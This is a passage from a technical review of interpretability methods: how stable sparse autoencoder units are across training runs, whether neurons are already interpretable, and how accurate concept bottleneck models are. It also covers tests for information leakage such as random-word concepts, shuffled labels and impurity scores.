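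Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, instead varied the amount of training data and compared each SAE with one trained on 500 million tokens. Peng and colleagues varied the SAE's size and data source. The three studies use different criteria for a match, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

| Study | What changed | Units with a match |
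|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | Starting weights | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | Starting weights | 30% |
| Ghosh and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | 5 million tokens of data | 2% |
| Ghosh and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | 50 million tokens of data | 29% |
| Peng and colleagues, embedding models | Size, from about 4,000 units to all larger sizes | About 70% |
| Peng and colleagues, embedding models | Source of the data | 26–59% |

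Some of the units without a match are meaningful. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a typical SAE's units appeared in none of the other eight. One unit without a real counterpart responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model's description predicted its activity well. Each run therefore misses some concepts that another run would find. Units that appeared in more runs had better descriptions on average, so repeated training could help designers choose which units to keep.

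SAEs can have this problem and still reconstruct features well. In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, SAEs trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed the network's features almost as well as the SAE trained on ten times as many, even though most of their units had no close match. This would be expected if many dictionaries fit the same features, as with the rotated bird concepts.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) offer a more benign explanation for why units differ between runs. They found that Llama-3.1-8B arranges concepts such as colours, ages and days of the week along curves or curved surfaces. An SAE can cover such a shape with many units that each respond to a small part of it. One run might divide a circle of hues at red, yellow and blue, while another divides it at orange, green and purple. Both describe the same circle,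 but one-to-one matching would count the units as different. This helps explain why units for continuous properties are unstable, but it is a weaker explanation for properties that are simply present or absent.

*Beyond SAEs* shows that a different training method, ConSDL, can make units more stable. An ordinary SAE computes all its activations in one step, which often gives a poor description of the input even when the dictionary is good. ConSDL instead searches for the best activations for each input, then recalculates their sizes without the sparsity penalty, which had made them too small. An extra loss discourages units that are active together from having similar dictionary vectors.

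The researchers compared ConSDL with six kinds of SAE on CLIP, the image network DINOv2 and two small language models. Across training runs, ConSDL's matched dictionary vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, and their activations had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures were 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the SAE average, but only 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best SAE on each measure. With about 12,000 units on CLIP, ConSDL learned roughly 9,000 that were similar in every run, compared with about 4,000 for an ordinary ReLU SAE.

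A method can find the same units on every run without those units matching human concepts. PCA always finds the same directions in the same data, but in the example of the red head and the striped wing, its directions mixed the two. *Beyond SAEs* also measured how well the single best unit identified each class in six image datasets, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On CLIP, ConSDL scored 0.52 and the ReLU SAE 0.48, while on DINOv2 they scored 0.44 and 0.45. ConSDL's large gain in consistency therefore brought little or no gain in agreement with human categories. ConSDL also takes more computation, and its designers have not tested it on models with billions of parameters.

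### Whether networks need decomposing at all

SAEs and factorisations replace a network's own neurons, the individual entries of its hidden layers, with new units. The usual reason is superposition, the theory that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, like the sunglasses, fog and stripes that shared two numbers in the earlier example. A single neuron would then respond to several unrelated things. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, describe dictionary methods as a promising alternative for this reason. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports direct evidence from one older image network, AlexNet, whose neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than its principal components did.

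In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers have misread the evidence for superposition. He examines neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, treating positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, and that he does not yet understand 2% to 4%. He thinks most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron starts with one concept and extends to related ones. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

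Researchers found the best-known neurons that mix unrelated concepts in the image classifier InceptionV1. Cammarata blames the classifier's design. Almost no neuron in its last layer was easy to interpret, but after he improved the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for all cars, but these neurons did not mix unrelated concepts. If this holds for other image classifiers, there is less reason to add an SAE before a bottleneck.

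The 90% figure comes from a preliminary audit, and Cammarata says it depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one concept. A more technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron will respond to a passage. The comparison was with random text, which is much easier to rule out than text on a similar subject. Tigges and colleagues also found some neurons that have several meanings.

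In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, a neuron can produce the same output for unrelated inputs. One neuron promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Although this neuron has one clear effect, a bottleneck unit that responded to both passwords and Gospels would confuse its users.

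A network may also use too many neurons for a short explanation, even if each one is clear. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE units. But in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each token to keep its prediction loss from rising by more than 2.9%. The number grew from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest, although it fell as a share of each model's neurons. This is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, which concerns the meaning of each neuron.

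The dispute is partly about vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues point out that a neuron counts as having several meanings only relative to a list of human concepts. A neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars looks like a mixture to someone with words for cats and cars, but it may detect a single shape they share. But users have to be able to understand a bottleneck, so a consistent pattern they have no word for is only partly useful.

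How well a CBM's units match human concepts may also depend on the backbone. CLIP's final image vector has no natural axes, because rotating the image and text vectors together would leave every similarity between them unchanged. Its individual entries are therefore not neurons in Cammarata's sense, which is a good reason for DN-CBM to use other directions. In a ResNet, the last features have passed through a ReLU, which acts on each entry separately and so singles out the original axes. A sparse head on those entries would take little compute and could serve as a baseline for models like UCBM. It might also be fairly readable, since raters in the LF-CBM study usually accepted the automatic names of ordinary backbone units.

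*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons can detect a given human concept. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons for harmful text based on what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So even interpretable neurons may not match a human concept as well as a unit trained to detect it.

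### Supervised units can learn the wrong cues

A supervised unit is assigned a named concept before training, but it may still respond to something else, and a low concept error does not rule this out. The supervised bottleneck of Koh and colleagues got about 3% of CUB's concept labels wrong, but a model that recognised only species could do equally well by looking up each species' attributes. If it identified the species correctly in 80% of photographs and otherwise chose one that differed in 15% of the attributes, it would get 0.2 × 0.15, or 3%, of the labels wrong.

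The edited bird images in *CBM-Bench* are a more direct test because they change an attribute without changing the rest of the bird. Supervised models usually missed the change. The artificial images may have confused the models for other reasons, but the frequent misses suggest that many units rely on cues elsewhere in the bird or its surroundings.

Units named by CLIP may also not match the human concepts their names describe. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) compares CLIP's scores for 312 bird attributes with human labels and proposes a model whose scores are closer to them. It also treats concept scores as better aligned when they vary less within a class and more between classes. Units that detect only species would do well on both of these measures, and the within-class measure would penalise a "black plumage" unit for separating male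 from female red-winged blackbirds.

Researchers could use edited images to test discovered and supervised units in the same way. They would first match the discovered units to concepts using ordinary photographs, then change one attribute at a time. If unit A in the earlier example represents beaks, replacing the beak should change its score, but replacing the wing should not.

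## Accuracy compared with supervised bottlenecks, and the part leakage plays

Accuracy matters because few people will accept a readable model that makes many more mistakes than a black-box model, but high accuracy does not show that the units match their concepts. The fairest test of concept discovery would be to train one bottleneck on human labels and another on discovered concepts, using the same backbone and photographs, but researchers have rarely done this.

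### Supervised accuracy on CUB

Koh and colleagues' joint model classified 80.1% of CUB's test photographs correctly, compared with 82.5% for their black-box model. Their independent and sequential models reached about 76%.

Several newer papers report lower figures for supervised bottlenecks, probably in part because they use smaller backbones, such as Park's ResNet-18. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of supervised bottleneck with and without a penalty on the information that the concept scores carry about the image. The last column of the table gives results for the better of their two versions of the penalty.

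| Study | Supervised model | CUB accuracy | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | Soft CBM (the head receives probabilities) | 67.5% | – |
| Park | Hard CBM (the head receives yes-or-no values) | 67.3% | – |
| Park | Concept embedding model | 69.6% | – |
| Park | LC-CBM (models which concepts occur together) | 72.4% | – |
| Galliamov and colleagues | Soft CBM, joint training | 70.8% | 72.7% |
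| Galliamov and colleagues | Hard CBM, joint training | 65.0% | 65.5% |
| Galliamov and colleagues | IntCEM (concept embeddings trained for interventions) | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| Galliamov and colleagues | AR-CBM (predicts concepts one after another) | 76.1% | 77.7% |

The accuracy lost by using a supervised bottleneck varies widely across these studies. Koh and colleagues' joint model was 2.4 points behind their black-box model. Galliamov and colleagues' soft joint model was 21.1 points behind their black-box model, which reached 91.9%. On AwA2, a set of animal photographs, the same kind of model was only 1.7 points behind.

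CUB also gives supervised bottlenecks an unusual advantage, because the majority vote gave each species its own set of concept labels. A model that predicted every label correctly could therefore identify the species from the labels alone. Correcting five concepts per photograph raised LC-CBM's accuracy to 96.9%. A user who made corrections using only what the photograph shows would probably raise it less, because the labels also describe parts of the bird that are hidden.

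### Comparisons that share a backbone

Sawada and Nakamura came closest to the ideal test. Their M-SENN, with 256 discovered units and no concept labels, reached 80.9% on CUB, compared with 80.1% for a supervised CBM. However, the supervised model's two error rates are identical to those in Koh and colleagues' paper, so Sawada and Nakamura may have copied them instead of retraining the model. M-SENN's weights also change with each image, which gives it an advantage.

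The DN-CBM, UCBM, LCBM and M-CBM papers compare their models mainly with LF-CBM and other models whose concepts come from a language model. Some of these comparisons use the same backbone for every model, as Rao and colleagues did with CLIP's ResNet-50 in their main table. These comparisons can show whether discovered concepts do better than a predefined list, but not how they compare with human labels.

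Accuracy figures from different papers are hard to compare because the training setups differ. With a ResNet-18, M-CBM reached 73.7% on CUB and Park's LC-CBM reached 72.4%. But M-CBM started from a network already trained to recognise the 200 species, while LC-CBM started from one trained on ImageNet. Park also held back 20% of the training photographs for validation, compared with only 10% in the M-CBM study. The black-box ResNet-18 reached 76.7% in the M-CBM study but 68.0% in the LCBM study. Given that gap of almost nine points, a difference of one or two points between bottlenecks from separate papers means very little.

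### Why meaningless units can classify well

Even a well-matched comparison can mislead if it considers only accuracy. Suppose a backbone describes each photograph with two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and the black-box model's score for a class is a₁ − a₂. Someone builds a bottleneck from two arbitrary directions and gives the units random names:

- pizza = a₁ + 2a₂
- Tuesday = 3a₁ + a₂

A head with a weight of −0.8 on "pizza" and 0.6 on "Tuesday" gives

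−0.8(a₁ + 2a₂) + 0.6(3a₁ + a₂) = a₁ − a₂,

so the bottleneck makes exactly the same predictions as the black-box model. The same works for n features and at least n units, as long as the units' directions are different enough to recover every feature. A dense head, which can use all the units at once, then loses nothing.

According to De Santis and colleagues, VLG-CBM demonstrated this with an untrained bottleneck. A dense head recovered the black-box model's accuracy once the number of units approached or exceeded the number of features. Other studies found that about half as many units as features can be enough.

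Many of the bottlenecks in this field are that large. On ImageNet, LF-CBM has 4,523 units and M-CBM has 2,648, both for a backbone with 2,048 features, and DN-CBM has 8,192 units for a backbone with 1,024 features. Even on CUB, M-CBM's 278 units are more than half the backbone's 512 features.

A sparse head makes this harder. If the head in the example can use only one unit, neither "pizza" nor "Tuesday" alone gives a₁ − a₂. Comparing accuracy is therefore more informative when each model is also limited in how many concepts it can use.

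### Counting the concepts behind a prediction

The VLG-CBM paper proposed the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero head weights per class. Researchers train each model's head with several strengths of the sparsity penalty, then compare the models' accuracies at the same NEC.

NEC also limits the total vocabulary when there are few classes. With three classes and an NEC of 5, the head can use at most 15 concepts. That may be too few for a varied class. ImageNet's pineapple class, for example, includes photographs of peeled fruit and of plants in a field, which need different concepts even though each photograph needs only a few.

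De Santis and colleagues therefore count contributions instead of weights. For one image and one class, a concept's contribution is the absolute value of its score times its weight. The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the average, over all images and classes, of the smallest number of concepts whose contributions add up to a set share of the total, usually 95%.

Suppose five concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The total is 10, so the target is 9.5. The first two concepts reach 9 and the first three reach 9.6, so the count is three. If the contributions are 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, the first four reach only 9, so the count is five. Both cases have five non-zero weights, so NEC would be the same for both.

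If the share is 100%, NCC equals NEC, provided that no concept score is exactly zero. At 95%, the head can keep a larger vocabulary. On the seven-class skin lesion dataset, M-CBM used 47 concepts and reached 72.8% accuracy at an NCC of 5, compared with 29 concepts and 69.4% at an NEC of 5. On CUB and ImageNet, accuracy differed by only about one point.

A low NCC does not guarantee a short explanation for every prediction. NCC is averaged over all classes, so on ImageNet the predicted class contributes only one of the thousand counts in the average. The 5% of contributions that NCC leaves out can also decide between two classes with similar scores.

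### Accuracy with about five concepts

De Santis and colleagues compared the accuracy of four models, both at an NCC of 5 and averaged over NCCs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. DN-CBM needs CLIP, so they tested it with two CLIP backbones. The other models used ResNet-18 for CUB and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The VLG-CBM in the table is again the class-agnostic version.

| Model | CUB, NCC 5 | CUB, average | ImageNet, NCC 5 | ImageNet, average |
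|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 74.2% | 72.2% | 73.6% |
| VLG-CBM, class-agnostic | 69.1% | 72.3% | – | – |
| LF-CBM | 58.1% | 71.1% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| DN-CBM, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.1% | 66.2% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| DN-CBM, CLIP ResNet-50 | 38.2% | 49.0% | 46.7% | 57.2% |
| Black-box model | 76.7% | 76.7% | 76.2% | 76.2% |

M-CBM was the most accurate bottleneck on both datasets, 3.0 points behind the black-box model on CUB and 4.0 on ImageNet at an NCC of 5. Its lead depends on how short the explanations have to be. On CUB, it was 15.6 points ahead of LF-CBM at an NCC of 5, but only 3.1 points ahead on average.

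With no limit on the number of concepts, DN-CBM reached 72.9% on ImageNet with CLIP's ResNet-50, because it could rebuild CLIP's features from many small contributions. With about five concepts, its accuracy fell by 26 points. DN-CBM's units therefore together hold enough information to identify a class, but a handful of them often don't.

The backbones explain some of DN-CBM's disadvantage. Its accuracy on ImageNet at an NCC of 5 was 13.5 points higher with the larger CLIP network than with the smaller one. The smaller network's features do contain the necessary information, since a plain classifier on them reaches 73.3%, 2.9 points below the ResNet-50 that M-CBM uses. But the features of a network trained on the task's classes may be easier to separate with a few directions. This applies even more to CUB, because M-CBM's backbone, unlike CLIP, was trained to classify the 200 species.

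The comparison suggests that concepts from a network trained on the task work better than a language model's list for the same network, though this depends on which models name, merge and label the concepts. With open models for all three steps, M-CBM's accuracy at an NCC of 5 fell only to 71.4% on CUB, but to 56.8% on ImageNet, below LF-CBM. The comparison does not show that discovered concepts are generally better than predefined ones, since M-CBM came first in it and DN-CBM, which also discovers its concepts, came last.

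UCBM was not in this comparison. On ImageNet it lost only 1.6 points of accuracy with about five contributing concepts, but Schrodi and colleagues counted concepts only for the predicted class and used a different backbone.

### Random words as concepts

If accuracy depends on what the concepts mean, replacing their names with random words before labelling should make a model much less accurate. De Santis and colleagues tried this on CUB. They put "bird" in front of random dictionary words, giving phrases such as "bird pizza", then labelled the photographs and trained the models as usual. The prefix made the labelling models more likely to match the phrase to at least some photographs.

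The original VLG-CBM came close to the black-box model's accuracy with random words as its concepts, at an NCC of only about 1.5. This happened because it looks for a concept only in photographs of the classes assigned to that concept. If "bird pizza" is assigned to the Laysan albatross, every photograph labelled with it shows a Laysan albatross, so the unit learns to detect the species.

A low NCC doesn't rule out leakage, because if each unit detects one class, a single unit can account for a whole prediction, and the model looks both accurate and concise. Leakage also affects earlier comparisons. Schrodi and colleagues' VLG-CBM results on ImageNet almost certainly come from the original version, because the class-agnostic version is too slow for ImageNet. The slight accuracy lead they found for VLG-CBM over UCBM on CUB and Places365 may therefore come more from class labels than from good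 concepts.

With the class-agnostic version, accuracy dropped for both real and random names, though real names did slightly better at low NCCs. M-CBM's real concepts had a clearer advantage over random words at NCCs of 3 to 5, but from an NCC of about 10, the two were about equally accurate.

Random words work as concepts partly because GPT-4.1 doesn't label the photographs at random. It might label round or orange birds as "bird pizza", and a unit trained on those labels would carry real information about the species. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that limiting NCC does not eliminate leakage, since models with random words still do much better than guessing. The difference in accuracy between real and random concepts at the same NCC is more informative than either accuracy alone.

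### Shuffled concept labels

Park used a stricter control that removes any connection between an image and its concept labels. Each training and validation image received the complete set of concept labels from another, randomly chosen image. This preserved how often each label occurs and how often labels occur together. A model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing, which gives 1% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

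| Model | CIFAR-100 accuracy with shuffled labels |
|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 1.0% |
| LC-CBM | 1.0% |
| Stochastic CBM | 5.0% |
| LF-CBM | 65.3% |

LF-CBM's accuracy was about the same as the 64.8% it reached with the correct labels. Its head uses continuous scores that training has rescaled to the same spread, so even small, meaningless variations between images can carry class information. The hard CBM and LC-CBM pass only yes-or-no values to the head. If the labels are unrelated to the images, these models can do no better than predict each concept's overall frequency, which does not help predict the class.

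Park had to switch off LF-CBM's usual filter for this test, because the filter would have removed every concept that failed to match its labels. LF-CBM's normal units may therefore still be meaningful, but the result means that the model could reach its normal accuracy even if they weren't.

UCBM, DN-CBM and M-CBM also pass continuous scores to a linear head, so a similar control would be useful for them. M-CBM's labels could be shuffled in the same way. UCBM and DN-CBM have no concept labels, so the nearest equivalent is to use random dictionary vectors, which Schrodi and colleagues have already tried.

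### When correct concept values make predictions worse

Correcting concept scores is another way to test for leakage. Correct values should help a head that relies on the named concepts, but they may lower the accuracy of one that relies on other information in the scores, because replacing the scores removes that information. Park replaced the scores of 50 concepts per image on CIFAR-10, in random order, with CLIP's labels, which were treated as correct. LC-CBM's accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.9%, while LF-CBM's fell from 86.7% to 77.8%.

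Labels from CLIP can be wrong, so *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon et al., 2026) uses artificial data with known concepts. The images show fictional robots of two types, "Glorps" and "Drents", which differ in the shape or presence of body parts such as feet and knees. The researchers chose the rule that links the parts to the type, so they know which concepts matter.

Their "discovered" concept set contains the concepts that human annotators would list after seeing a limited sample of robots, not units that a model finds without labels. The true rule depends on whether the feet are pointy or flat. The training sample contains only six of the ten kinds of feet, so the annotators list six separate foot shapes and miss the general concept.

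| Concepts | Standard or label-free CBM | After correcting all concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Listed from a sample, with correct labels | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Listed from a sample, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

A black-box model reached 88% accuracy, and the CBM beat it only with the true concepts and corrected scores. In the second row, the concept labels were correct, but the list of concepts was incomplete. After all corrections, the model correctly classified 92% of the robots with familiar feet but only 77% of those with unfamiliar feet, because no listed concept described the feet.

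In the last three rows, correct values made the label-free CBM less accurate. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced each score with the model's own yes-or-no answer, 1 for scores above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Accuracy fell by a similar amount even though no answer had changed. The head must therefore have used differences between scores on the same side of 0.5.

Some of those differences may be legitimate, since a score of 0.6 for pointy feet indicates more uncertainty than 0.95, and a head can reasonably use that information. But uncertainty alone does not explain why the correct values made predictions worse. Models with human labels, by contrast, generally performed better with the correct values than with their own predicted values.

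### Measuring leakage when labels exist

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* defines leakage with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let Cᵢ be the true label of a concept, Ĉᵢ the model's representation of it, and Y the class. There are two kinds of leakage:

- **Task leakage** means that I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), so the representation reveals more about the class than the concept label does.
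- **Inter-concept leakage** means that I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), so the representation reveals more about another concept j than the label of concept i does.

Suppose there are four equally common bird species and two of them have red heads. The label "red head" halves the number of possible species, so it gives one bit of information. If the model's "red head" scores are 0.9 and 0.8 for the red-headed species and 0.2 and 0.1 for the other two, every rounded score is correct. But the exact score identifies the species, so it gives two bits, and the second bit is task leakage.

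These definitions require true concept labels, which discovered concepts do not have, so sparsity limits and random-word tests are indirect substitutes. For supervised models, Galliamov and colleagues used two established scores, both of which are better when lower. The Oracle Impurity Score measures unwanted information within individual concepts, and the Niche Impurity Score measures unwanted information spread across the whole set of concepts.

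| Model on CUB | Oracle Impurity Score | Without the most useful half of the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Soft CBM, joint training | 4.69 | 16.29 |
| Soft CBM with the penalty | 2.01 | 13.26 |
| IntCEM | 8.74 | 20.85 |
| AR-CBM | 3.90 | 14.16 |

Removing useful concepts raised the score sharply in every model, as one would expect if training puts the missing class information into the remaining concepts. The penalty reduced leakage but did not prevent this increase.

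On CUB's full set of concepts, the penalty reduced the soft CBM's leakage and raised its accuracy. AR-CBM was also slightly more accurate than IntCEM, with less than half its impurity score. But those concepts are complete enough to identify the species, so a model can be accurate without any other information.

### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* addresses the more common case where the concepts do not determine the class. For example, a model that classifies animals without a concept for scales may be unable to recognise reptiles from its other concepts. Formally, I(Y; X | C) is greater than zero, so the image X contains information about the class Y that the concepts C lack. A model can use this information only by letting it bypass the named concepts, which the paper counts as leakage. The paper concludes that designers should control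 leakage instead of trying to eliminate it.

It calls leakage benign if each concept's representation can be split into a part for the concept and a remainder, and two conditions hold:

1. The remainders together contain the class information that the concepts lack.
2. The information about each concept is in the part that an intervention changes.

To encourage this, the paper adds a loss for predictions made with all the true concept values filled in. If R stands for the remainders, the head then receives C and R, and the lowest loss it can reach is

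H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C),

where H is the uncertainty about the class. Training cannot change H(Y | C), so it can lower the loss only by putting more of the missing class information into R. The proof assumes that the second condition already holds and that the head is flexible enough. The paper suggests that training will tend to meet the second condition anyway, because using the supplied concept values is simpler than storing the same information again elsewhere.

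With this loss, the paper's hybrid model of 22 labelled CUB concepts and 500 unlabelled units reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a CBM with very little leakage. It recognised the 22 concepts almost as well as that CBM, with an average ROC-AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%. The two models' heads also shared, on average, 4.3 of the five units with the largest weights for each species. Two CBMs of the same kind with different random seeds shared 4.5, while a hybrid model without the extra loss shared only 2.0 with the CBM.

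It is hard to dispute the first part of the argument, that a model needs other information to separate two species reliably when the concepts cannot. But that doesn't justify putting this information inside the score for "red head". A hybrid model keeps most of it in separate units, where users can at least see that something besides the named concepts affected the prediction. The paper counts both designs as leakage, although the difference matters greatly to someone reading the explanation.

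The overlap in the largest weights is also weaker evidence than it seems. The head gives the named concepts large weights, but 500 smaller terms can add up to more than five large ones, as in LF-CBM's dense ImageNet model. The hybrid model's gain of almost 26 points must come largely from information outside the 22 concepts. A better measure would be the share of each class score that comes from the named concepts.

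Leaked information can also fail on new data. In the robot experiment, concept embedding models stored the shape of unfamiliar feet in their vectors. A classifier trained on the vectors of those robots recovered the shape with 99% accuracy, but one trained on robots with familiar feet identified it only 30% to 90% of the time. The paper fairly treats such problems as general weaknesses of neural networks, but many people want a concept bottleneck so they can find out when a model relies on something like the background of a photograph.

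The paper suggests that its argument applies most strongly to models that obtain their concepts without human labels, because their concept sets are incomplete too. But its extra loss requires concept values to fill in. These values can come from CLIP for LF-CBM, which the paper tried on CIFAR-10, and could come from GPT-4.1 for M-CBM. UCBM and DN-CBM have no comparable source, so they can't be directly trained or checked for benign leakage.

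Concept discovery also gives designers less reason to accept leakage when their concept set is incomplete, because they can add discovered concepts instead of relying only on labelled ones. M-CBM came within three points of its black-box model's accuracy on CUB with about five contributing concepts, although the random-word tests suggest that part of this accuracy also comes from leakage. Where concepts are still missing, designers could put the extra information in separate units and report how much those units contribute, as Guide Labs does for the residual in Steerling-8B.
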